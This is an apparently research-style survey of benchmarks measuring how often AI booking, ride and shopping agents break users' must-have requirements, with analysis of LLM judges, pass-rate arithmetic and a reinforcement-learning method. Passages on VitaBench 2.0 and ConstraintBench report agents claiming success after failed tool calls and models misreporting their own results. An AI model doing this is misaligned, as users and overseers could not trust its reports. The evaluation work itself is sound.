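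An LLM judge rates the plan from one to five stars on the soft requirements and explains its rating. The system generates three plans and puts the one that breaks the fewest hard rules first. The top plan can therefore still break a must-have, so the user has to read the list of broken rules before accepting it.

The model checker is exhaustive, but it works on translations of the rule and the plan. In one test, the rule was that the cook must receive at least one snack during the cooking process. The correct translation is

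F(cooking_active & snack_given)

which means that at some point cooking is under way and the cook gets a snack. The language model produced F(snack_given). A plan that provides the snack an hour after dinner would satisfy this formula, and the model checker would correctly report that it had found no violation of the wrong rule. To catch such mistakes, U-Define translates each rule back into ordinary language and asks the user to confirm it. This works only if the user notices that "during the cooking process" has disappeared.

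Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.12% for translated rules and 97.4% for translated plans. These figures measure how closely the text of 36 rules and three plans matched translations written by one of the researchers, not how many translations were correct. A longer name for the same action lowers the score even if the meaning is unchanged, while replacing "and" with "or" changes only one symbol but can change the rule completely. The researchers found 13 cases of wrong names for actions or conditions and four translations that left out a logical operator, as in the snack example. A wrong name can matter too, because a model checker would treat "mom_external_battery_charger" in a rule and "mom_takes_battery_charger" in a plan as different things.

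### Language models as judges

*VitaBench* uses an LLM judge for hard requirements as well, partly because some tasks involve a recommendation or plan that leaves no trace in the database. For each task, people write a checklist called a rubric, with items such as "restaurant within 500m". The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads the conversation in ten-turn windows that overlap by two turns. Every item starts as false. The judge changes it to true when the agent satisfies it, gives a reason, and carries the updated checklist into the next window.

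The Meituan team says an item stays marked as satisfied permanently, but the judge's instructions allow it to change the item back to false if the agent reverses a correct decision. Allowing the change is better, because with permanent marks an agent could recommend a restaurant 300 metres away, book a different one two kilometres away, and still get credit for the first.

The researchers compared this judge and three simpler versions with human verdicts on conversations by one agent, GLM-4.5. They report agreement as Cohen's κ, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

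| Judge's method | Attempts the judge passed | Correct verdicts on whole tasks | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, in windows | 20% | 95% | 0.828 |
| Rubric, whole conversation at once | 19% | 90% | 0.604 |
| No rubric, in windows | 91% | 22% | 0.018 |
| No rubric, whole conversation at once | 82% | 32% | 0.067 |

Without a rubric, the judge passed 91% of the attempts, while the version whose verdicts best matched people's passed only 20%. A judge that is only asked whether the agent did a good job is likely to miss most violations, even when it is given the same conversation.

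κ is more informative than raw accuracy here because most attempts failed. If about one attempt in five succeeded, a judge that failed every attempt would be right about 80% of the time. Reading the whole conversation at once gave nearly the same pass rate as using windows but clearly lower agreement, so the judge was passing some attempts that should have failed and failing others that should have passed.

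The best version of the judge was right on only 88.5% of individual rubric items. Its verdicts on whole tasks were more accurate because one failed item is enough to fail a task, so a mistake about another item often doesn't change the verdict. The lower figure is more relevant to measuring how often agents break a specific requirement, such as a price limit. The comparison also covers only one agent's conversations, and a judge may make different mistakes with an agent that writes more persuasively.

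*VitaBench 2.0* gives its judge, GPT-4.1, more detailed instructions. If a requirement concerns an order, the judge must confirm that the agent placed it, since an agent may report success even when the tool call failed. Addresses and notes to the courier can be worded differently from the rubric if they serve the same purpose, but quantities must match exactly and deliveries must not be late.

The judge also has to ignore concessions. If the simulated customer says that fewer items or a later delivery is fine, the requirement still counts as failed. This makes sense in a test, because the language model playing the customer may agree to something its script does not allow, and the agent should not benefit. But a real customer can relax a requirement, as the DiDi user did by accepting a ride for more than $40. *Trip+* allows for this by writing the customer's changes of mind into the task.

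### Code, judges and the errors they make

Code can reliably check prices, dates, seat numbers and anything else that a database records in a standard form. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect the rule. Checking whether a hotel is in a quiet area requires interpreting guest reviews that mention a nightclub or thick windows. Automated tests usually use an LLM judge for this.

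Code could read a "quiet" field in a hotel database without error, but the value would still depend on the judgement of whoever filled it in, and a hotel has a reason to call itself quiet. U-Define has the same problem if a user marks "the hotel must be in a quiet area" as hard. The model checker can test the rule, but only after a language model has decided whether the plan describes the area as quiet. U-Define also sends a soft wish such as "ideally under $200" to the LLM judge, although code could compare the two numbers. It would be better to choose the method by the kind of evidence available, and to use the user's wording only to decide whether a failure counts as a violation.

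Mistakes in extracting the requirements are a more serious weakness because they affect code and judges equally. If the list omits the smoking rule, the checker will approve a smoking room, and if the list wrongly treats breakfast as essential, the checker will report a false violation. Researchers who build a test can write the correct list themselves, but a checker in a real booking service has to extract it from each new message. The same code could therefore have a much higher error rate in a real service than in a benchmark.

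Fees cause errors even when the list is correct. The hotel calculation in *COMPASS* doesn't add taxes or service charges separately, so it gives the true cost only if the nightly price already includes them. The model answer for the trip to Arches gives a total of $1,445.30, although the flight ($560) and hotel ($870.30) it lists add up to $1,430.30. The extra $15 may be the price of the guided tour, which the user's budget for flights and hotel did not cover. The difference wouldn't matter with a limit of $6,000, but with a limit of $1,440 it would determine whether the checker reported a violation.

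When there is no evidence of whether a room meets a requirement, counting the case as a failure is cautious but may reject a suitable room, while counting it as a pass may miss a violation. A separate "unknown" result, as in the pseudocode, at least keeps such cases out of both the pass and failure counts. An LLM judge can look for evidence elsewhere in the conversation, but it may accept the agent's own assurance that the room is non-smoking.

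Simulated customers add another source of error. If the customer leaves out a requirement, the checker may still hold the agent to it, and the agent can fail a test it had no way of passing. In *COMPASS*, annotators found mistakes in how the simulated customer revealed information in 4.0% of the messages they reviewed. *VitaBench* analyzed 76 failed rubric items from conversations with Claude 4.1 Opus and attributed 9.2% of them to the simulated customer.

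The true share may be higher, depending on what counts as a mistake. The same team regards "prefer non-spicy food" as a harmless variation in how the customer words "cannot eat spicy", though only "cannot eat spicy" is a must-have. If the rubric contains "cannot eat spicy" but the customer says "prefer non-spicy food", an agent that orders a mildly spicy dish because nothing else is available has followed the request it received, and the judge will still record a failure.

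## How often must-haves are broken

Researchers can report how often an agent meets must-haves in two ways. The pass rate per requirement is the share of all individual must-haves that the agent's choices met. The pass rate per request is the share of requests for which the agent's choice met every must-have. Customers care about the rate per request, because a non-smoking room in the right city on the right nights is still unsuitable if it costs €25 a night more than their limit.

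Suppose an agent handles ten requests with five must-haves each and breaks five of the 50 must-haves. Its pass rate per requirement is 90%. Its pass rate per request, the share of requests with every must-have met, depends on how the failures are spread. It is also 90% if all five failures are in one request, but 50% if they are in five different requests.

If every request has n must-haves and the agent fails a share f of the tests, the share of requests with a violation is at least f and at most n × f or 100%, whichever is smaller. A narrower estimate needs an assumption about how the failures cluster. The simplest is that they are independent, so failing one requirement doesn't change the chance of failing another. If the agent meets each must-have with probability r, it then meets all n with probability rⁿ.

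| Pass rate per requirement | Per request, 5 must-haves | Per request, 8 must-haves | Per request, 10 must-haves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 43% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 92% | 90% |

An agent that gets 19 conditions out of 20 right will therefore fail about four requests in ten if each request has ten conditions.

Real failures are often correlated. An agent that searches the wrong weekend may get both the dates and the price wrong, which concentrates failures in fewer requests and raises the pass rate per request. Competing requirements can spread failures over more requests and lower that rate. For example, if the cheap hotels are all far from the park, an agent that meets the price limit is more likely to break the distance limit.

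GPT-5.2's timing failures in *WorldTravel* were somewhat clustered within itineraries. It failed about 22% of the timing tests but 67% of the itineraries. If every itinerary counts equally, the failed itineraries must have failed about a third of their timing tests on average.

The feasibility rate is the percentage of requests for which the agent chooses something that meets every must-have. It falls when an agent crashes, invents a hotel or never makes a recommendation, even though the agent hasn't booked anything that breaks a must-have. The violation rate can therefore be at most 100% minus the feasibility rate.

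### Booking trips with search tools

*COMPASS* is one of the most useful sources for these rates because it can check every recommendation against a complete list of acceptable trips. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the open Qwen3 models, on 281 trips to US national parks. Its database, built from real Booking.com data, contains more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers.

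The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models generally recommended a feasible trip in 70–90% of COMPASS tasks, similar to the 76% of attempts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 left correct bookings in CRAB-Bench. Most COMPASS tasks have seven or eight must-haves. If a task has eight and they are independent, an agent that meets each one about 96–99% of the time will still fail on 10–30% of trips.

These rates probably make agents look better than their first suggestions would, because the software scores only the final recommendation. By then, the more attentive simulated customers have complained about any violation they were shown. *COMPASS* also counts how many extra messages an agent needs after the customer has revealed every requirement. An agent needs extra messages when it offers nothing or proposes a trip that breaks a must-have. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed far more of them than GPT-4o, although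 the two had similar final success rates.

Feasibility rates fell as the number of requirements grew. GPT-5 and the Claude models still had high rates with eight or more must-haves, but the rates of most other models dropped sharply beyond seven. The drop persisted even when the customer had stated the requirements and pointed out violations. The Qwen3 models had particular difficulty when a flight was added to the hotel booking, and often failed to find any feasible trip. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept high feasibility rates on those tasks.

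Part of the gap between models comes from basic tool-use errors. Qwen3-8B made an invalid call about 12% of the time, compared with 1.45% for GPT-5 and 0.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that cannot search properly is unlikely to find an acceptable trip, so some of the weaker models' failures have nothing to do with how they weigh must-haves against wishes.

An agent can make valid tool calls and still propose an infeasible trip. In one conversation, a researcher played a traveller who wanted the cheapest five-day trip from JFK airport to Yellowstone in August, for at most $2,200. GPT-5 looked for weekday departures, expecting them to be cheaper, and sampled flights from the beginning, middle and end of the month. Claude Sonnet 4 searched only two departure dates, 5 and 12 August, and gave no reason for choosing them. It also proposed hotel dates that did not match the flights, which made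 the trip infeasible.

*COMPASS* calls a recommendation optimal if it is feasible and ranks near the top of the feasible set on what the user asked the agent to optimise, such as price. The models met this standard in only 20–60% of tasks, even though users explicitly asked for things like the cheapest option. The rate depends on how near the top a trip must rank. Over five runs of the whole test, Claude Sonnet 4's average solve rate, which appears to be its feasibility rate, was 67.9%. It recommended a trip in the best 20% of the feasible set in 52.6% of tasks, in the best 10% in 40.5%, and in the best 5% in 33.7%.

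About half of Claude Sonnet 4's feasible recommendations were therefore among the best 5% of feasible options. An agent picking at random from those options would manage that only one time in 20, so the model was clearly optimising to some extent, but it fell well short of what the user had asked for.

The main cause was that models searched too little. Models that retrieved more offers tended to find better trips, but only if they could interpret the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 different valid tool calls in a task, and when it did, its optimality rate dropped. When it could write Python scripts that called the tools, it searched more widely without this drop, and the share of tasks in which it found a top-10% trip rose from 57% to 66%.

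### Solving the problem without tools

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that satisfying the constraints is harder than optimising. It contains 200 problems, 20 in each of ten areas of operations research, the field that studies decisions such as how to schedule staff or route delivery vans. The model reads a full description of the problem and must write a complete solution in one response, without tools or feedback. Software then checks every constraint and compares the result with the best possible solution, found beforehand by the optimisation program Gurobi.

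| Model | Feasible answers | Average quality of feasible answers | Feasible and within 0.1% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 95.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 93.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 94.0% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 89.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 94.8% | 8.5% |

Quality here is how close a solution comes to the best possible value. If the cheapest valid plan costs $100, a valid plan that costs $105 scores 95%. The best model broke at least one constraint or gave no usable answer in 35% of tasks, but its valid answers were on average within about 5% of the best possible value.

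Responses with no usable answer count as infeasible. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most, with 13, and leaving those tasks out would raise its feasibility rate from 49% to about 52%. In most such responses across the six models, the model used up its output allowance on reasoning before reaching an answer.

Feasibility rates also varied widely between areas. In facility location, where the model decides which warehouses to open and which customers each one serves, 85.0% of answers were feasible. In crew assignment, where it divides workers' hours among tasks, the six models produced one feasible answer in 120 attempts. Without the two hardest areas, crew assignment and project planning, GPT-5.2-pro's feasibility rate would have been 80.6%, within the range that *COMPASS* reports. Some of the difference between the two tests therefore comes from the choice of problems.

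Tso and colleagues also classified all 4,314 broken constraints. About 64% came from project planning and crew assignment, where the models seemed to misunderstand the problem's structure. For example, they often gave project tasks less time than the description required. Another 16% came from bin packing, mostly because models put items in bins that did not exist. Only 105 violations, or 2.4%, involved exceeding a budget, capacity or similar limit in facility location and order fulfilment, often by a small margin.

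Project planning, crew assignment and bin packing account for 80% of the broken constraints but only 57% of the infeasible answers, because a model that misunderstands a problem can break dozens of constraints in one answer. Counting broken constraints therefore overstates how much these three areas contribute to the overall failure rate.

For an agent that books or buys things, the closest comparison is probably the 615 violations in vehicle routing, portfolio optimisation and shift scheduling. The models mostly interpreted these problems correctly but missed particular conditions. They planned otherwise valid delivery routes that reached a customer outside the time window, or favoured high returns in a portfolio that held less than the minimum share of defensive assets. The portfolio errors resemble an agent choosing a highly rated room that exceeds the price limit, although the violation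 alone does not show whether the model lost track of the condition or gave it too little weight.

The models also misreported the results of their own plans. Each of the six gave a wrong value for the quantity it was optimising in 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. In one task, for example, GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment but reported a value 2.3 times the true one. An agent that made the same mistake with a total price could tell a customer that an affordable trip was over budget, or the reverse.

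### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Much of the difference comes from the tools. In *COMPASS*, an agent can enter the dates, the number of guests, a maximum price and a minimum review score into the hotel search. This keeps many infeasible offers out of the results, so choosing a feasible one is fairly easy. Finding the cheapest trip in August is harder, because each search covers only one pair of dates and the agent has to decide how many pairs to try.

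The *ConstraintBench* models cannot filter out bad answers in this way. In one facility location problem, a car company must supply its dealerships from a set of parts centres. Each dealership needs an open centre within 50 distance units, two particular centres cannot both operate, and another can open only if a fourth also opens. The model has to meet all these conditions at once, and a single mistaken assignment makes the whole answer infeasible. Tso and colleagues point out that companies would normally have a model formulate the problem and let a solver find the answer, so their rates reflect the model's unaided reasoning more than its performance in normal use.

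The two tests also measure optimality on different scales. *COMPASS* ranks a trip among all the feasible trips, while the *ConstraintBench* quality score measures how far a result is from the best value. In the Death Valley task from *COMPASS*, the cheapest of the 51 feasible packages costs $1,062.60 and the user's limit is $1,400. A $1,400 package would cost 31.8% more than the cheapest, so it would score 68% on the *ConstraintBench* scale even if it were the worst feasible choice. A $1,150 package would score 92%, but *COMPASS* would count it as a top-10% choice only if no more than about four packages were cheaper.

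A quality of 89–96% is therefore less demanding than it sounds. On the stricter *ConstraintBench* measure, which requires an answer within 0.1% of the best, GPT-5.2-pro succeeded in 30.5% of tasks, or 47% of those in which its answer was feasible. The 47% is close to Claude Sonnet 4's result in *COMPASS*, where about half of the feasible trips were in the best 5%. The criteria differ, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence, but the *ConstraintBench* models also had trouble optimising.

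Facility location is the clearest example. None of the models' 102 feasible answers came within 0.1% of the best possible cost, and the median answer cost 9.41% more than necessary. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models used reasonable rules of thumb, such as opening cheap warehouses and assigning nearby customers to them, which satisfy the constraints but miss the best combination.

The *COMPASS* rates are the better guide to how often must-haves are broken in an ordinary hotel or flight booking, where search filters can enforce many of the conditions. *ConstraintBench* is more relevant when conditions depend on one another, as in a tour with fixed entry times in several cities, because no hotel or flight search can filter for such conditions.

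### Longer trips and longer conversations

*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much lower pass rates on long trips. The agent plans a visit to two or three Chinese cities while a simulated customer adds and tightens requirements. A conversation can include 15 user messages and more than 150 tool calls. The hardest tasks are of four kinds: those with especially long conversations, those with impossible requests that the customer later withdraws, those with ambiguous requests, and those where the agent must switch between two plans or merge them.

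The test reports two pass rates. A strict pass requires the plan to meet every user requirement along with 12 general rules about whether the trip is workable. A loose pass still requires the four most basic of those rules, but allows two violations of the other eight and one broken user requirement. These are the results for four of the models, with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Easy tasks, strict | Medium tasks, strict | All tasks, strict | All tasks, loose |
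|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% | 13.0% | 18.5% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.0% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 20.0% |

(The text of the paper gives 18.5% as the best strict score on the easy tasks, but the results table shows that this is GPT-5.2's score on all tasks.)

The loose rate is a poor guide for anyone with a firm requirement, because a plan that meets every condition except the budget can still pass, even though the customer could not accept it. The strict rate can understate how often plans meet all the user's requirements, because a plan can meet them all and still fail on a general rule. GPT-5.2's strict rate of 18.5% is therefore a lower limit on how often it met all the user's requirements, and the true share could be considerably higher.

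Shen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 passed 18.5% of tasks on the strict measure when it reasoned before answering, but only 0.5% with reasoning switched off. No model passed any of the strict tests that involved ambiguous requests or requests the customer later withdrew. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates describe the systems of early 2026. Newer agents will probably still do worse on harder tasks, since longer trips with more conditions give any agent more opportunities to fail.

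*Trip+*, from June 2026, tested 18 models on conversations in which the traveller's needs or the circumstances change, and found that no single model was the most reliable throughout. Gemma 4 31B, one of the smaller models, was best at deciding whether to plan, ask a question or report that nothing fits, and at carrying out new requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was best at keeping to the conditions the traveller had set earlier.

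Meeting the must-haves didn't guarantee a good trip. Many plans in *Trip+* were workable but exhausting, or ignored the preferences in the traveller's profile. In *COMPASS*, agents often met the budget but missed cheaper trips.

Pass rates are also low in *VitaBench*, where the judge that agreed best with people passed only 20% of GLM-4.5's attempts. This is a pass rate per request, and the 80% that failed may include attempts that broke no must-have, because some checklist items may concern other things.

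### Visa's shopping test

In November 2026, the payments company Visa published a test of shopping agents in which 42.8% of attempts failed. Visa (2026) gave 22 models from 12 developers 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 990 attempts. The best models passed 82.2% of their attempts and the worst passed 28.9%.

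Roberts (2026) reported in the *Fortune* magazine article *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that agents based on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse shared first place. A Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. Another AI agent played the customer. In the TV tasks, its needs included compatibility with a child's games console, a 30-day return period and the Dolby Vision picture format. It mentioned some of them at the start, and the shopping agent had to ask about the rest.

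To pass, an agent has to discover every requirement and then make the right decision, which may be to buy nothing. Visa designed the rule this way so that a lucky guess would not count. An agent that buys a suitable TV still fails if it never asked about the games console, so the 42.8% failure rate includes purchases that met every must-have.

According to the press release, about 54% of the failed attempts ended in a purchase. Multiplied by the overall failure rate, that means the agent bought something and failed in roughly 23% of all attempts, which is the upper limit on how often it bought a product that broke a requirement. The remaining failures, about 20% of all attempts, ended without a purchase. In those, the agent may have turned down a suitable product, or it may have been right not to buy but found too little information to justify the decision.

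Visa says that in the failed purchases, either the product did not meet the requirements the agent had identified or the agent had not uncovered all the requirements. It does not say how many failures there were of each kind, and the two need different remedies. An agent that knows about the 30-day return period and buys a TV without one has broken a stated must-have, but one that never learned about the return period needs to ask better questions.

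Some evidence suggests that poor questioning was a large part of the problem. The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their attempts on average, while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. But models must uncover the requirements to pass, so some of this difference results from how attempts are scored. More capable models may also be better at both asking questions and choosing products. The five most expensive models had a pass rate of 67.1%, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest.

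A week later, 蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, a Taiwanese news report on Visa's local announcement, gave slightly different figures, with a pass rate of 56.6% and 53% of failures ending in a purchase. If the total was still 990 attempts, the difference in the pass rate is about six attempts. As before, at most about 23% of attempts ended in a purchase that broke a requirement.

In *EComAgentBench* (2026), an agent has to work out what the customer wants from the request, a profile and follow-up questions. The paper compared several earlier shopping benchmarks and found that none showed where a failed requirement had come from, even when they gave partial credit. Without that information, researchers cannot tell whether an agent ignored a condition or never found it.

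### Ordering rides

There is much less evidence on rides than on travel. The best score in *RideWay*, 87.4%, comes from only 58 tasks, so a different selection of tasks could easily have changed it by several percentage points. An attempt can also fail for reasons other than a broken must-have. DiMA's 87% for whole conversations is similarly limited because it combines several kinds of order information.

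Neither result shows how often an agent ordered a car that was too small, too late or too expensive. Measuring that would require recording each passenger's requirements and reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of must-have. FTF-Bench separates must-haves from wishes, but its models answer from screenshots and do not order rides.

*ConstraintBench* includes vehicle routing problems, which resemble ride ordering in that vehicles must reach places on time. On average, 41.7% of the models' answers were feasible, ranging from 10% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 80% for GPT-5.2. The most common error was missing a customer's delivery window. However, the models had to plan routes for a whole fleet from a written description, whereas a ride agent usually orders one car, and the app calculates its route and estimates its arrival time. A passenger's chance of getting a late car could therefore be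 far lower than these failure rates, and the *RideWay* and DiMA figures are too broad to show whether it is.

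## Misreading which requirements are mandatory

Pass rates show how often agents fail but not why. An agent may fail because it misreads the request, treating a must-have as optional or a wish as essential. Ju and colleagues argue that this is the main reason models fail on FTF-Bench. To test this, they gave models the same tasks both as ordinary requests and with every requirement labelled as a must-have or a nice-to-have.

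### How FTF-Bench works

FTF-Bench contains more than 3,500 pairs of a screenshot and a request. Volunteers collected screenshots of home pages, product pages, shopping carts and other screens from shopping, booking, and map or ride-hailing apps. For each pair, the model either names an option or replies that nothing qualifies.

In single-answer tasks, exactly one option meets every must-have. In multiple-answer tasks, several do, and the model has to choose among them using a ranked list of wishes. In unanswerable tasks, no option does, and the model should refuse.

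ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 model wrote the requirements and the answers. For a single-answer task, it picked the correct option, then wrote the smallest set of must-haves that identified it, so that dropping any one of them would make another option qualify. It also wrote wishes so that a wrong option satisfied more of the high-priority ones than the correct option did. For an unanswerable task, each must-have had to be met by at least one option on the screen, but every option had to fail one or two must-haves. The wrong options are deliberately tempting, so models probably fail more often on these tasks than on everyday requests, where the most attractive option may also meet every must-have.

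Doubao then turned each list of requirements into a single conversational request. The paper gives the example "book a non-smoking hotel for two people, preferably with breakfast included".

Four trained annotators checked the results, with at least two reviewing each task. They judged whether the request was realistic, whether the answer was correct and whether the requirements were in the right category. They found an error in 28.62% of the generated answers. About two thirds of these errors were in requests they also considered unrealistic, but in 9.90% of all tasks the request was reasonable and the answer was wrong.

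The annotators seem to have removed or corrected most of these errors. If they had all remained, a model that always chose correctly would have scored only about 71%, but four models scored around 80% or more. Some errors may remain, though, so a few of the best models' apparent failures could be mistakes in the answer key.

Doubao also judged the models' answers and was one of the models tested. It scored slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on ordinary requests, so it had no obvious advantage. But if Doubao misread a screenshot when it wrote a task and the annotators missed the mistake, any model that read the screenshot correctly would lose the point.

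### Scores with and without labels

Ju and colleagues call the ordinary request the Direct condition. In the Upper condition, the model receives the correct labels, and its score is meant to be the best it could achieve with a perfect understanding of the requirements. The published instructions for both conditions state that an option missing any must-have is ineligible, so the comparison tests whether models can identify the must-haves, not whether they know that must-haves come first.

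The last column below is the share of each model's errors that disappeared when it received the labels. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, failed 65.5% of tasks without labels and 22.4% with them, a drop of about two thirds.

| Model | Direct (ordinary request) | Upper (labelled) | Errors removed by labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.75% | 84.26% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 80.86% | 82.49% | 9% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 80.59% | 82.24% | 9% |
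| OpenAI o3 | 79.68% | 82.33% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.57% | 67.72% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 51.99% | 55.03% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.48% | 77.60% | 66% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 26.13% | 47.25% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25.28% | 45.72% | 27% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 24.11% | 50.76% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.05% | 57.69% | 46% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 19.73% | 43.38% | 29% |

The labels raised the scores of six models by more than 20 percentage points and those of the other six by about 3 points or less. The models that did worst on ordinary requests gained the most.

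These overall scores don't always weight the three types of task equally, even for the same model. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 33.5% without labels and 76.4% with them, while GPT-5 scores 81.2% and 82.4%. Labels therefore help Qwen2.5-VL-72B much more than GPT-5, whichever way the scores are averaged.

### Do the labels show that misreading is the main cause?

The argument for attributing most of the errors to misreading is that models are more accurate when given the labels, and the labels supply only what the models had misunderstood.

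The first step holds for only some of the models. With labels, most of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's errors disappeared. But GPT-5 still failed 17.5% of tasks with labels, compared with 19.1% without, and it scored slightly lower with them on single-answer tasks (83.57% against 85.21%). About six in seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors remained. Misreading may have caused some of the leading models' errors, but it can't be the main cause, because most of them remained after it was corrected.

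The small gains among the leading models may also be partly noise. Labels raised Doubao's score by 1.65 points, but its score on ordinary requests varied far more when Ju and colleagues changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Across six temperatures, the score ranged from 71.92% to 82.65%, with no steady trend. The answers at temperature 0 matched those at each higher temperature in only 70–78% of tasks.

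The second step is also uncertain, because the labelled version splits a conversational sentence into separate items. This could help a model that understood the priorities but overlooked a condition in the middle of the sentence. FTF-Bench does not include a version with the requirements listed but not labelled, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the list alone.

Accuracy also combines different kinds of error. In a single-answer task, a wrong answer can be a violation or a needless refusal. In a multiple-answer task, the model may choose an option that meets every must-have but ranks lower on the wishes, which is not a violation. The error rate on unanswerable tasks is the closest to a violation rate, since any option the model names there breaks a must-have. Labels reduced GPT-5's error rate on these tasks from 19.8% to 17.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 70.4% to 16.9%.

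Some failures may come from misreading the screenshot. A model that reads €165 as €135 will choose the wrong room whether or not the price limit has a label. FTF-Bench has no text version of its screenshots, so it can't measure how often this happens, but *WorldTravel* suggests that the effect can be large. GPT-5.2's share of feasible itineraries fell from about 33% with text to 19.33% when it had to extract the travel information from images.

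### Why the largest Qwen model did worse than the middle one

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored about half as high as the smaller 32B version on ordinary requests, although it did better with labels. Ju and colleagues suggest that the 7B model lacks the basic ability to tell must-haves from wishes, while the 72B model treats wishes as must-haves because it tries to satisfy everything the user mentions.

The 72B model scored lowest, at 29.62%, on unanswerable tasks, where refusing is correct. It should have done well on them if it treated every wish as essential and refused when no option satisfied them all. It could still be treating every wish as essential but picking the closest option instead of refusing, which would lead to wrong choices in all three types of task, consistent with its scores. But a model that ignored the must-haves would score similarly, so telling the two explanations apart would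 require checking the model's individual answers.

It can also be unclear why a model gave a particular wrong answer. The annotators who reviewed model errors found that models often failed to follow must-haves, sometimes treated wishes as must-haves and occasionally put the wishes in the wrong order. In one of these failures, a model recommended a room with two double beds to a user who needed a king-size bed for a party of four. The model may have treated the king-size bed as optional, forgotten it or misread the room description, and the recommendation would look the same in each case.

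### Training a model to sort requirements

If misreading requirements causes errors, training a model to classify them should reduce those errors. Ju and colleagues tried this with First Things First Reinforcement Learning (FTF-RL). Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

For each task, the model writes five attempts. Each attempt has to list the must-haves and nice-to-haves, explain its reasoning and give an answer. The training program scores the attempts and adjusts the model to favour those that scored above the group's average, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. An attempt can earn three rewards:

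- The format reward is 1 if all the parts are present and correctly marked.
- The answer reward is 1 if a judging model finds that the answer matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise.
- The requirement reward depends on how accurately the attempt sorts the requirements into the two categories.

The requirement reward uses a measure called macro-F1. For each category, the program calculates precision (the share of requirements placed in the category that belong there) and recall (the share of requirements belonging to the category that the model placed there). It combines the two and then averages the results:

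F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = (F1 for must-haves + F1 for nice-to-haves) / 2

A ride request might have three must-haves (four passenger seats, an arrival time and a price limit) and two wishes (an electric car and a high driver rating). If a model wrongly calls the electric car a must-have, its precision for must-haves is 3/4 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.86. For wishes, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The macro-F1, which is the average of the two, is 0.76. A model that called all five requirements must-haves would get only 0.38, because its F1 for wishes would be zero. Averaging the two scores therefore stops a model from earning a high reward by calling everything a must-have.

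Ju and colleagues trained models on 90% of FTF-Bench and tested them on the rest. The percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fit a test set of 362 tasks, divided as follows:

| Type of task | Before training | After FTF-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer (138 tasks) | 46.38% | 57.97% |
| Multiple-answer (163 tasks) | 32.52% | 58.90% |
| Unanswerable (61 tasks) | 44.26% | 42.62% |
| All 362 tasks | 39.78% | 55.80% |

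Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 58 more tasks after FTF-RL training. Most of the gain came from multiple-answer tasks, and the model solved one fewer unanswerable task. FTF-RL therefore made it better at choosing among options but not at recognising when every option breaks a must-have. Three other models also improved, by 6 to 7 points overall, with small gains on unanswerable tasks.

To see which rewards mattered, Ju and colleagues repeated the training with one of them removed each time. This is called an ablation.

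| Rewards used to train the 7B model | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.8% |
| All three | 55.8% |
| All except format | 54.5% |
| All except requirement classification | 52.4% |
| All except answer | 48.3% |

Removing the requirement reward lowered the score by 3.4 points, or about 12 tasks, and left nearly four fifths of the gain from training. A difference of 12 tasks could easily change with another training run. But the format reward still required the model to list the requirements by category, so the model still had to sort them.

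The last row supports the misreading explanation more strongly. A model still improved by 8.5 points when training rewarded it for using the format and classifying the requirements, but not for correct answers. Some of that gain may come from the format alone, because writing out the conditions and the reasoning can help a model with many kinds of problems.

The trained 7B model also did better on tests unrelated to booking. Its score rose from 43.40% to 47.43% on LogicVista, which uses visual logic puzzles, and from 24.67% to 25.65% on MathVision, which uses maths problems with pictures. Ju and colleagues take this as a sign that learning to prioritise requirements improves reasoning in general. But FTF-RL could equally have taught the model to work through problems more carefully, which would also explain part of its improvement on FTF-Bench.

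### A discrepancy in the 7B baseline

The 7B model scored 39.78% on the test set before training. Its score in the main results, which cover the full benchmark, is 21.05%. Ju and colleagues say they checked that the test set is representative, and an appendix compares four models on both.

| Model, ordinary requests | Full benchmark | 10% test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.75% | 84.91% | 3.2 points |
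| OpenAI o3 | 79.68% | 81.09% | 1.4 points |
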